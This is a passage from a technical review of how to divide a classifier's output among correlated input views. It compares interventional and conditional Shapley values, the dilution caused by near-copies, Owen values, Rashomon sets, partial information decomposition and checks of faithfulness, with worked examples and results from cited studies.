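| B + C | Interventional | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B + C | Conditional | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

The score doesn't use B, yet B's conditional share is 0.9. B's reading of 2 predicts a reading of 1.8 for A, so the payoff of B alone is 1.8, and B's share is half of that. Replacing A with B in the formula swaps the interventional shares completely but changes each conditional share by only 0.2.

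The conditional shares would mislead the first engineer. If A got stuck at zero, the engineer's output would fall by 2, and if B got stuck at zero, the output would not change. The interventional shares predict both results correctly, while the conditional shares get both wrong. But a scientist who saw B's interventional share of zero might conclude that B held no information about the case, even though B is nearly a copy of A.

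The same pattern appears in averages over a dataset. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) divides the variance of a model's output, $2X_1+X_3$, among three features. The model does not use $X_2$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. The interventional shares of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 4, 0 and 1, and the conditional shares are 2.72, 1.28 and 1.

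### The case for interventional removal

The dispute began with SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. Its payoff was defined by conditional removal, but the software computed the interventional payoff as an easier approximation. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warned that this approximation could give very wrong explanations for dependent features, even with a linear model, and proposed ways to estimate the conditional payoff.

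Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the shortcut is the right quantity, because a method for explaining a model should give no credit to a feature the model ignores. In their example, a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and both features equal the result of the same coin flip, 0 or 1. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. Conditional removal credits each feature with ¼, while interventional removal credits $x_1$ with the whole ½.

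This doesn't contradict the dummy axiom, because with conditional removal $x_2$ adds to the payoff when $x_1$ is missing. Janzing and colleagues accept this but reply that people care whether the model depends on the feature, not whether the payoffs do.

Janzing and colleagues' deeper argument comes from the theory of causality, which distinguishes observing a value from setting it. An engineer who observes that A reads 2 learns something about B, because a common cause moves both. Setting A's input to 2 by hand leaves B's input unchanged. Janzing and colleagues separate the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into a program. They ask how the program's output responds to those numbers, and the causal relations in the world don't matter for that question. Setting the inputs in $S$ and leaving the others alone gives exactly the interventional payoff.

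They also tested both methods on linear models with known coefficients, where the target for each feature was its coefficient times its distance from its average. The interventional shares came closer to the target, but this adds little to the argument, because in a linear model the target is the interventional share.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls conditional removal fundamentally flawed. If A causes B, a causal version of the Shapley value adds A first and credits it with everything it predicts. For the score A + C, A then gets 2 and B gets 0. If B causes A, B is added first and gets 1.8, which leaves A with 0.2. These results average to 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, exactly the conditional shares. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal turns a correlation into two opposite causal claims and averages them. The calculation is right, but the objection applies only to readers who interpret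 the shares as causal effects, since treating them as a measure of shared information involves no causal claim.

### The case for conditional removal

The main objection to interventional removal is that it runs the classifier on inputs that could never occur. Rozenfeld, who prefers this method, gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone under 16. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, the combination of "never married" with "husband".

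When two standardized views A and B correlate 0.9, the gap A − B has a variance of $2(1-0.9)=0.2$ in real data, a standard deviation of 0.45. If A and B come from different cases, the variance is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. About a third of these mismatched pairs are more than 1.34 apart, compared with about three in 1,000 real cases.

A weighted sum treats every view separately, so it does not react to such combinations, but a more flexible classifier may. Suppose an engineer changes the score A + C by adding 10 points whenever B exceeds A by more than 1.5. Fewer than one real case in 1,000 triggers the rule, so the new score is almost always identical to the old one, and is still 3 for the worked case. But with B at 2 and A drawn at random, the rule applies 69% of the time.

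| Removal | Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | No | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional | Yes | −1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Conditional | No | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Conditional | Yes | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

When only B is present, the rule raises the interventional payoff by 6.9 points, which shifts half of that amount, about 3.5 points, of credit from A to B. The changed score depends on B, so giving B some credit is reasonable. But the 3.5 points come almost entirely from inputs that the system will hardly ever receive.

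In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) argue for conditional removal mainly on the grounds that two models that give the same output on all real data should get the same explanation. Interventional removal, unlike conditional removal, does not guarantee this. Interventional payoffs also average over outputs that nobody has checked, on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a neural network may behave erratically.

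The difference between interventional and conditional shares matters when someone has a motive to hide what a model uses. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the data. The interventional share of sex dropped to zero, while the conditional shares were similar for both networks. Zero is correct in the sense that Janzing and colleagues care about, since the network had stopped responding to that input. But an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know that the predictions had hardly changed.

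Frye and colleagues also tested explanations of outliers. They created cases with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, except that in 1% of cases the first five features followed the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found every such case. A correct explanation should give those five features the five largest shares. The interventional explanation failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while the conditional explanation failed far less often. These outliers break the usual correlations between features, and interventional removal breaks them too, so it turns ordinary cases into outliers.

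When the classifier is as good as possible, conditional removal also gives the same results as retraining, without the need to retrain, because its payoff for a coalition is the best prediction that the coalition's views allow. For the least-squares combination from the late-fusion example, $0.316A+0.316B+0.4C$, the conditional payoff with only A present is $0.316a+0.316\times0.9a=0.6a$, which is what a model refitted on A alone would predict. The interventional payoff is $0.316a$.

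Frye and colleagues checked this on a survey of drug use. They trained one random forest to predict LSD use from ten other yes-or-no answers, and a separate forest for each of the $2^{10}$ coalitions. The conditional shares of the single forest agreed with the shares from retraining. This agreement depends on a good model. For the score A + C, for example, the conditional payoff of B alone is $0.9b$, while the best prediction of the target from B is only $0.6b$.

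### Choosing by the question

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between the two methods depends on the goal. Interventional removal, which is "true to the model", suits someone who wants to know how a particular program works, while conditional removal, which is "true to the data", suits someone who wants to learn about the world rather than the program.

The paper supports each half with an experiment. In the first, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by share, set up to ten of them to the average value one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For a model linear in the log-odds, this result was certain in advance, because setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly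 the interventional share. The experiment does confirm that applicants can use the interventional share to answer their question about the model, provided that they can change one feature without changing the others.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered, and then fitted a lasso. Ranking genes by conditional share recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional share, because conditional shares can be nonzero for correlated genes that the lasso dropped.

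The researchers also found a faster way to get a similar result. An elastic net spreads its weights over correlated genes, and its interventional shares worked about as well as the lasso's conditional shares. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional shares took six hours. A scientist who wants to credit redundant views can therefore change either the removal method or the model.

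In another example, the researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it received a share of the credit because it correlates with the other four features. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, the same calculation could reveal that a model was using it indirectly. The paper adds that a simple check of correlations could also reveal this.

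Later work has mostly accepted that the two methods measure different things. Gnasso writes that the choice between them is unsettled and that neither is better for every purpose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both kinds of share in a test for unequal treatment. Sarpong and Commey conclude that researchers should report the removal method with the shares, because readers cannot interpret the shares without it.

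Explanations may be easier to understand when they ignore the correlations between features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), human analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution. This breaks even more correlations than interventional removal, which takes all the missing features from one real case and so preserves the correlations among them. A clear explanation may still describe the model's behaviour on inputs that don't exist.

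When a whole view is missing, taking all its features from one real case gives values that can occur together. A blood test from another patient may conflict with the scan, but it is a possible blood test. Splicing in single features can also create impossible combinations of values within a view.

### Estimating what is likely

Interventional removal needs only a set of real cases to draw from. Conditional removal needs to know which values are likely given the views present, which is known exactly only in simulations. Any error in the estimate carries over into the shares. In the worked case with the score A + C, B's conditional share equals the correlation $\rho$, so an engineer who estimates $\rho$ as 0.7 when it is 0.9 gives B 0.7 and A 1.3. The shares still add up to 3, because the payoffs of the empty coalition and of all the views together do not depend on the estimate, so checking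 the total will not reveal the error.

Averaging the output over past cases that match the present views exactly is the obvious estimate, but it fails for continuous measurements, where no two cases match. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens when the case being explained is in the dataset and all its readings are unique. The only match for any coalition is then the case itself, so the first view added already gives the full output. In the worked case, A, B and C would each get 1, whatever the weights.

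Aas and colleagues use less strict matches. One of their methods gives each past case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the current readings, and others assume the data follow a normal distribution or a related form. Frye and colleagues train a neural network to generate plausible values for the missing views. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) computes conditional Shapley values, so users don't have to program such methods themselves.

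Regression avoids generating the missing views. The average output given the present views is the prediction that minimises squared error, so an engineer can train a model to predict the fused score from those views alone. For the score A + C and the coalition B, the regression finds a slope of 0.9, so a reading of 2 for B gives the payoff of 1.8. Each coalition needs its own regression except the empty and full ones, so three views need six and five views need thirty. Fitting these regressions is far easier than modelling how likely every possible scan is for a given blood test.

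An engineer can also train one model for all the coalitions by blanking out views at random. Yeh and colleagues prove that the model that best fits the training cases under this method is again the exact-match average, with its equal shares. A very flexible network would therefore approach the wrong answer as its fit improved. They acknowledge that restraining the network during training can prevent this.

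Olsen and Christensen (2026) compared these approaches in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, extending *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023). The true payoffs are unknown on real data, so they measured the squared gap between the model's output and the estimated payoff, averaged over coalitions. A smaller gap means a better estimate, but even a perfect estimate has a gap because the present views don't fully determine the output.

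| Data | Average correlation between features | Gap when ignoring dependence | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish) measurements | 0.89 | 8.68 | 1.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 |

Ignoring the dependence between features, which amounts to interventional removal, gives by far the worst estimate of the conditional payoff on the shellfish data, where the features are most correlated. It also doubles the gap on the wine data, where the correlations are weak, so a low average correlation does not make the two methods interchangeable.

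Olsen and Christensen propose using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets, which can predict the output for a new coalition without further training. On the full shellfish data, it beat the previous best method by 3.3% and took about four minutes instead of twelve hours, although on different hardware. It did worse than random forests on the wine data, with a gap of 0.129 against 0.071. The model being explained there was itself a random forest, whose output jumps in steps, and Olsen and Christensen advise using an estimator that resembles the model.

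Gnasso studied how a wrong estimate of the dependence between features affects their average shares over a dataset. The error in a share can grow no faster than the square root of a standard measure of distance between the true and estimated dependence. In one simulation, low values of two features occurred together more reliably than high values, but the software assumed a normal pattern. One feature's share came out 0.11 too low and the other's 0.09 too high, while the independent features were almost unaffected.

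Strong correlation between features can make the uncertainty estimates unreliable even when the assumed pattern is right. Gnasso's method gives each share an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the intervals contained it only 73% and 68% of the time, and more data did not help. Gnasso recommends reporting a single share for such a pair, or computing the intervals by repeated resampling. According to the same paper, neither *shapr* nor *xplainfi* provides intervals of proven reliability for conditional shares.

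### Compromises

Several researchers have tried to keep the causal logic of interventional removal without its impossible inputs. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) draw the missing views without regard to the present ones, then discard every combination that falls outside a region of plausible inputs. A classifier trained to recognise unrealistic cases can define that region. Blöbaum and Minorics had previously argued, with Janzing, for interventional removal, so they are conceding part of their opponents' point.

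In the worked case, suppose that a combination is plausible if A and B are within 1.34 of each other. When only B is present and equals 2, the plausible values of A average 1.26, so B's share of the score A + C is 0.63 and A's is 1.37. The planted rule for gaps above 1.5 can no longer affect the shares, but the compromise still gives B credit for a score that doesn't use it, though less than the 0.9 from conditional removal. Widening the plausible region moves A's share towards 2 and B's towards 0, but lets in more unrealistic inputs.

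Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with two features that had a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. Conditional removal gave the second feature more credit than the first in more than 30% of 500 cases, their method did so in 4%, and interventional removal never did. They then changed the model's behaviour outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional removal gave the second feature more credit in more than half of the cases, and their method did so in about 10%.

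Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely combinations of features get little weight. They prove that this payoff is the only one satisfying a set of axioms about both the model and the data. Taufiq and colleagues object that the shares then explain the product and not the model. In their counterexample, the output is $\exp(x_1^2/2)$ and the features are independent and normal. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets a share of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

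The remaining compromise, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, uses knowledge about causes. It keeps conditional removal but averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, so it gives up the symmetry axiom. In the census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley share but the largest asymmetric share, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy, because it helps predict many of the later features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) extends this work by intervening on the links in a causal diagram.

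These methods require knowing the causal order of the views, and many sets of views have none. A person's face and fingerprint do not cause each other, and neither do two text classifiers' scores for the same message. Without a causal order, the asymmetric method goes back to averaging over all orders and gives the ordinary conditional shares.

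## How redundant views change the shares

The Shapley shares of A, B and C are 0.189, 0.189 and 0.16, so C ranks last. Suppose an engineer adds a score D that is nearly a copy of A and B. It correlates 0.9 with each of them and 0.6 with Y, and it is independent of C. A, B and D now get 0.129 each, and C, still at 0.16, ranks first, although A and C each predict Y exactly as well as before.

The shares fall because near-copies divide a sum that hardly grows. If $k$ scores each correlate 0.6 with Y and 0.9 with one another, the share of Y's variance that they explain together is

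$$\frac{0.36\,k}{0.1+0.9\,k},$$

which never exceeds 0.4. The copies are interchangeable, so each gets one $k$th of it.

| Number of near-copies | Variance explained together | Shapley share of each | Leave-one-out effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.379 | 0.189 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.386 | 0.129 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.396 | 0.040 | 0.0005 |

This dilution matters when people use the shares to rank views or to pay for them. If each view's owner were paid in proportion to its share, the owner of B could raise their total share from 0.189 to 0.257 by adding D. A's owner would lose about a third of their payment, even though A had not changed.

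### Dispensable one at a time

In the original example, A alone explains 0.36 of Y's variance, but its leave-one-out effect is 0.019. Its Shapley value, 0.189, is the average of the two.

The leave-one-out effect of B is also 0.019, but removing both views lowers the explained variance by 0.379, from 0.539 to 0.16, twenty times as much as removing either alone. Dropping every view with an effect below 0.05 would remove both at once. Each effect applies only to a single removal from the current set of views. Once A is gone, the effect of B rises to 0.36, so anyone pruning views has to remove one and recompute the effects before considering the next.

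Au and colleagues found the same pattern in a support vector machine trained on simulated data. The target was $2U+V$ plus a little noise, with $U$ and $V$ independent. Two nearly identical groups of features measured $U$, and a third group measured $V$.

| Group | Alone (new model) | Leave-one-out (new model) | Shapley (scrambled features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy of $U$ | 3.93 | −0.01 | 4.12 |
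| Second copy of $U$ | 3.93 | 0.00 | 4.01 |
| $V$ | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.54 |

The Shapley column is on a different scale because scrambling puts wrong values into a fixed model, which adds error and roughly doubles the payoffs. The proportions are still informative. $U$ accounts for four fifths of the target's variance, and its two copies get 43% and 41% of the Shapley total, so each copy gets about half of $U$'s share.

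### The objection to Shapley values

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley values do not solve the problem of correlated features and are much more expensive than the leave-one-out effect. They consider a target

$$Y=\beta X_1+\gamma(X_2+\dots+X_d)+\text{noise}$$

and ask how important $X_1$ is. If the features are independent, both measures give $\beta^2$, as they should. The trouble starts when all the features are exact copies of one another. If only $X_1$ enters the formula ($\gamma=0$), its leave-one-out effect is 0 and its Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$, which is close to 0 when there are many features. If $X_1$ is the only feature that does not enter the formula ($\beta=0$), its leave-one-out effect is again 0, but its Shapley value can be large. With ten features and $\gamma=1$, the payoff is 81 and $X_1$ gets a tenth of it, 8.1. The paper prints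 a larger figure because it omits the division among the features, but the argument survives the correction.

They also question whether the axioms suit statistics. Shapley's formula averages over every coalition, most of which make poor models that nobody would use. The efficiency axiom forces the shares to add up, though there is no obvious reason importance should be additive when features interact. It is also hard to explain what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, whereas a leave-one-out effect has a plain meaning.

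They propose instead that importance should depend on how $Y$ responds to a feature, not on how the feature correlates with others, and that in a linear model it should equal the squared weight. In linear models, a normalised leave-one-out effect meets this requirement. It divides the ordinary effect by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For A, that is 0.019 divided by 0.19, or 0.100, the square of its weight of 0.316. Another such measure is the decorrelated effect, the value that the leave-one-out effect would take if the feature were independent of the rest. It removes the influence of correlation in non-linear models too. Estimating it requires combining readings from different cases, which can produce impossible combinations, as interventional removal does.

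Verdinelli and Wasserman compared the measures in four simulations with 1,000 cases each. In the simplest, $Y=5W$ plus noise, so the squared weight of $W$ is 25, and one other feature, $Z$, correlates with $W$. When the correlation is 0.9, the exact leave-one-out effect of $W$ is 4.75 and its Shapley value is 14.9. $Z$ has a Shapley value of 10.1, even though the formula for $Y$ does not include it. The normalised effect of $W$ stays at 25.

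When the target was $5\cos W+5\cos Z$, the Shapley value rose with the correlation between $W$ and $Z$, while the ordinary leave-one-out effect fell. As the two cosines move together more, there is more variance to share, but each feature becomes easier to replace. The decorrelated effect was the least sensitive to correlation overall, but it failed badly in a simulation where $Z$ was close to $3W^2$, because most pairings of $W$ with another case's $Z$ were impossible. The researchers conclude that correcting for correlation replaces one distortion with another, and they recommend the normalised effect and advise against Shapley values for general use.

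These comparisons favour the normalised effect partly because they judge it against the squared weight, which it was built to return. That standard suits a simulation in which a formula with fixed weights generates $Y$, but it suits A and B less well because they measure much the same thing and their weights depend on which other measurements are included. The squared weight of A is 0.36 when only C accompanies it, 0.100 when B is added and 0.046 when D is added as well. A's Shapley value falls from 0.36 to 0.129 over the same steps, so the normalised effect dilutes A's share even more than Shapley's formula does.

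### The case for equal division

Defenders of Shapley values reply that dividing the credit is the right response to overlap. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Williamson and Feng, who point out that leave-one-out measures give zero to both of two interchangeable predictors, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive amount. The symmetry axiom requires equal amounts, and giving A more than B would require a reason from outside the table of payoffs. There was no such reason for the weights in the sparse kernel mixtures, which gave A 56% of the weight in one sample and 8% in another.

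Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) give a harder case in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. The target is the product $ZW$ of two independent variables, plus noise, and $Q$ is a noisy copy of $Z$. Each variable alone explains nothing. If the correlation between $Q$ and $Z$ is 0.9, the leave-one-out effects of $Z$, $W$ and $Q$ are 0.19, 1 and 0, and their Shapley values are 0.23, 0.635 and 0.135. $Q$ gets credit, although it is not in the formula for the target, because $Q$ and $W$ together predict most of the target when $Z$ is missing. They describe this credit as "not an error", since the Shapley value is meant to divide shared information.

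The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what "importance" should mean. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match measures to decisions. A view's value alone helps someone looking for a cheap substitute for the full set. The leave-one-out effect helps someone deciding whether to pay for one more measurement. Shapley values suit cases where several correlated measurements capture the same thing and someone must divide credit among them. In such a division, A's fall from 0.189 to 0.129 is correct, because three views now share the credit that two shared before. The fall doesn't mean that A has become less informative.

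Shapley values are also a poor guide to which views are redundant. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give the example of a chain in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and $Y$ is $X_3$ plus noise. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing, yet the Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83 respectively. They propose taking the smallest amount that a feature adds in any order, instead of the average, which gives 0, 0 and 1 and correctly picks out $X_3$.

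Taking the minimum gives A and B 0.019 each, so both views still look dispensable when considered one at a time. It also relies on a condition that Zheng and Raskutti state, that a feature that adds nothing to some coalition must add nothing to any larger one. The coin-flip label breaks this condition, so the minimum would make both flips look redundant.

### Treating copies as one view

The most direct remedy for dilution is to treat the near-copies as a single player. A, B and D together then get 0.386 and C gets 0.16, and further copies can raise the pooled share to at most 0.4. Jullum and colleagues recommend grouping dependent features because their joint contribution is otherwise split into many small shares that are easy to overlook. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a related check, growing a group around one feature by repeatedly adding whichever feature correlates with it most. Starting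 from A, adding B raises the group's leave-one-out effect from 0.019 to 0.379, which shows that the overlap with B had masked A's value.

Pooling requires deciding which views belong together. A clustering algorithm, such as the one based on mutual information in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023), can form the groups, but someone still has to choose where to divide them. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard and suggest computing shares for several groupings. The choice affects the shares. If an engineer pools B and D but leaves A out, the pair gets 0.202 and A gets 0.183, so A receives nearly as much as B and D combined even though it is no better than either.

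A pooled share also depends on how well the model uses the group. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of features with equal influence on the target but different correlations within each group. In a random forest, the group with the weakest internal correlation scored less than half as much as the one with the strongest. Dividing a group's score by its number of features can also mislead. In another simulation, one group had six features, two of them useful, and the other had two features, one of them useful. The larger group held twice as much information but scored lower after the division.

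The Owen value keeps the groups and still gives every member a share. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as applying Shapley's rule twice, first to divide the total among the groups and then to divide each group's share among its members. Equivalently, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it averages a view's added payoff over only those orders in which the members of each group are adjacent. The Winter value extends this to groups within groups.

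The Owen value limits what an owner can gain by duplicating a view. Suppose B and D form one group because they have the same owner, while A and C stand alone. The owner of B and D then gets 0.202, up from 0.189 before the duplication, compared with 0.257 under the ordinary Shapley value. However, B and D get only 0.101 each, little more than half of A's 0.183, although all three views are interchangeable. The Owen value gives equal shares to interchangeable groups and to interchangeable members of the same group, but not necessarily to interchangeable members of different groups. This is reasonable when the groups reflect something real, as in the fraud example in *Dimensions of Power* (2026), where the grouped features belong to the same channel of evidence. If the groups are arbitrary, the difference between 0.101 and 0.183 is arbitrary too. If A, B and D all belong to one group, the Owen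 value gives each of them 0.129, the same diluted share as under the ordinary Shapley value.

### Reporting a range

An analyst can report both a view's leave-one-out effect and its value alone instead of choosing one number. A and B then each range from 0.019 to 0.36, while C is 0.16 on both measures. The wide ranges indicate that other views can replace A and B, but not which ones, so the analyst also needs to measure the effect of removing pairs of views.

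Au and colleagues obtain this information by building a model one group at a time and repeating this on 100 subsamples of the data. In their simulation with two copies of $U$, the procedure chose one copy as the best starting group 46 times and the other 54 times. It always added the $V$ group next, which cut the squared error from 1.2 to 0.2. It then added the remaining copy in only 15 of the 100 runs. The near-even split at the first step and the rarity of the final addition together show that the two copies are substitutes.

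With three or more views, the Shapley value can also fall outside the range. In the example with the target $ZW$, $Z$ explains nothing alone and has a leave-one-out effect of 0.19, yet its Shapley value is 0.23. $Z$ contributes most when $W$ is present and $Q$ is absent, and neither end of the range is computed from that coalition.

### Comparing equally accurate models

Redundant views also allow very different models to predict equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to find all the models of a given type whose accuracy is close to the best and report the range or distribution of a feature's importance across them.

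The best weighted sum of A, B and C has weights 0.316, 0.316 and 0.4 and explains 0.539 of Y's variance. Among weighted sums that explain at least 0.52, the weights of A and B can each be anything from 0 to 0.63, but their sum varies only between 0.49 and 0.77, and the weight of C varies only between 0.26 and 0.54. So the data show that a good model must include C and at least one of A and B, but they barely constrain the choice between A and B. A single model's weights or interventional shares would not show this.

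The same thing happens in larger searches. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected many near-optimal models on simulated data in which every hundredth feature carried the signal. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, its correlated neighbour, and the two had similar importance scores. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by the loss from leaving each one out, using either the single best tree or 10,000 near-optimal trees. On the "bank" data set, the two rankings had an agreement of −0.22, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The ranking from the best 100 trees had an agreement of 0.64 with the one from 10,000, so 100 trees recovered much of what the single best tree missed.

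This approach is limited because its results depend on which models are considered and how much accuracy one is willing to give up. If the tolerance for weighted sums is zero, A's weight is exactly 0.316. Widening the tolerance widens every range, including C's. An engineer can list all the good models for small trees and weighted sums, but can only train a sample of them for large neural networks, and that sample may cover a narrower range than the full set.

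### Redundant, unique and joint information

Partial information decomposition attacks the problem at its root by giving overlap a number of its own. Williams and Beer introduced it in 2010. For two views, it splits their mutual information with the label into four parts: redundant information $R$, which either view supplies; unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one of them supplies; and joint information $S$, usually called synergy, which appears only when both are present. The parts obey three equations:

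$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S,\qquad I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2 .$$

With mutual information as the payoff, the value of the first view alone is therefore $U_1+R$ and its leave-one-out effect is $U_1+S$. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, $U_1+\tfrac12R+\tfrac12S$. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (Mages and Rohner, 2024) also notes this. A single number for each view cannot distinguish the three kinds of information, so very different pairs of views can have the same Shapley shares. In each of the three pairs below, the two views together supply one bit about the label, and the numbers for each view are in bits.

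| The two views | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the label | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin flips, where the label is whether they differ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half a bit each, with no overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Losing one view would be harmless in the top row but fatal in the middle one. Subtracting the leave-one-out effect from a view's standalone value gives $R-S$, so a pair with equal amounts of overlap and synergy would look the same as the bottom row. The range from the previous remedy does not distinguish the two cases either.

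The decomposition could do this, but only after someone defines one of its parts, because it has four unknowns and only three equations, as *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out. A widely used definition considers every possible way the two views could depend on each other while each keeps its own relation to the label. A view's unique information is the least information about the label that it adds to the other view in any of these cases.

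Under this definition, A and B both have zero unique information, because they have the same relation to Y and one permitted arrangement makes them exact copies. If the scores are normally distributed, 0.322 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.022 bits are joint. The redundant part would still be 0.322 bits if A and B were uncorrelated, because the definition ignores their actual correlation. This would surprise someone who thinks of redundancy as two views repeating each other.

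*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, published in November 2025, turns this definition into a score for models that take an image and a text. It estimates the four parts from the model's internal representations, using the model's output in place of the true label. It then reports each view's unique information as a percentage of the two unique parts combined. On a standard set of questions about images, the text's percentage ranged from 53.6% to 60.9% across four models. On a test of reasoning about pairs of images, it ranged from 48.6% to 65.2%. Because the target is the model's output, these percentages describe what drives the model's answer, whether or not it is correct.

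The score leaves out the redundant and joint parts that the decomposition was meant to reveal. In SmolVLM, one of the models, the redundant part ranged from 0.15 to 0.25 bits across the layers and the joint part from 0.25 to 0.48, compared with 0.57 to 0.85 for the text's unique part. When two views have the same relation to the output, as A and B have to Y, both unique parts are zero and the score is undefined. The researchers checked their score on outputs such as $X_1+X_2$, where the two inputs are independent and identically distributed, and found about 50% for each. By the exact definition, both unique parts are zero here too, so the even split must come from estimation errors.

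A view's percentage can also rise when the view loses information. Shuffling the text's words raised the text's percentage from 57.4% to 61.2%, and adding noise to the image raised the image's percentage from 42.6% to 44.9%. Replacing the text with meaningless filler did lower the text's percentage, to 52.3%, as one would hope.

*Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) also builds a model on the decomposition, and during training it assigns the redundant part to one of the two views at random, with equal probability. On average, each view gets half, the same division that the symmetry axiom requires.

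With three or more views, the decomposition can be inconsistent. In one example, two views are independent coin flips, a third records whether they differ, and the target is all three readings. Any two views determine the third, so the total information is 2 bits. But each view's bit is available both from that view and from the other two combined, and the decomposition needs a separate 1-bit term for each of these overlaps. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) shows that the terms add up to more than the total under any measure of redundancy. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no decomposition of this standard kind can be consistent for every system of three or more views. The number of terms also grows quickly. Five views have 32 coalitions but 7,579 terms, according to *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural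 Representations* (2022), and six views have more than 7.8 million terms.

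## Experiments and theorems on faithfulness

Mixing weights, Shapley shares and information measures can give different attributions for the same classifier, so researchers need ways to test them. An attribution is faithful if it matches how changing the system's inputs changes its output. Researchers check this mainly with synthetic data, by deleting or inserting views, by retraining, and by intervening on a model's internals. Correlated views complicate all of these checks.

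### Four kinds of check

Researchers can test an attribution method by generating synthetic data from a known formula and checking whether the method recovers that formula. But a classifier trained on the data may work differently from the formula. If the formula uses feature A and the classifier has learned to use B, a near-copy of A, an attribution that credits B is faithful but fails the test. Taufiq and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the model by hand, but that doesn't show how the method performs on trained classifiers.

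A deletion test replaces one view with a stand-in and records how the output changes. An insertion test starts with stand-ins for every view and restores one. The results of both tests depend on the choice of stand-in, and attributions that use the same stand-in score better. The two tests also disagree when views overlap. Suppose a system raises an alarm when either view A or view B passes a threshold, and both do. Deleting either view leaves the alarm on, so each seems to contribute nothing, but restoring either one alone sets the alarm off, so each seems to contribute everything.

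A model retrained without one view can use another as a substitute. For example, the classifier $0.6A+0.4C$ explains 0.52 of Y's variance, and setting A to its average reduces this to 0.16. A new model trained on B and C also explains 0.52. The original classifier therefore relies heavily on A, although a designer could build one that performs as well without it.

The last kind of check is to set a feature inside a network to zero (ablation) or add to it (steering), then see how the output changes. If two features carry the same signal, ablating one may change the output very little. Ablation may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

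We can compute several of these checks for the best weighted sum of the three scores, $0.316A+0.316B+0.4C$. Here deleting a score means setting it to its average, and the figures are changes in the share of Y's variance that the sum explains.

| Check | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the view from the fixed sum | 0.100 | 0.16 |
| Insert the view alone into the fixed sum | 0.279 | 0.16 |
| Retrain without the view | 0.019 | 0.16 |
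| Retrain on the view alone | 0.36 | 0.16 |

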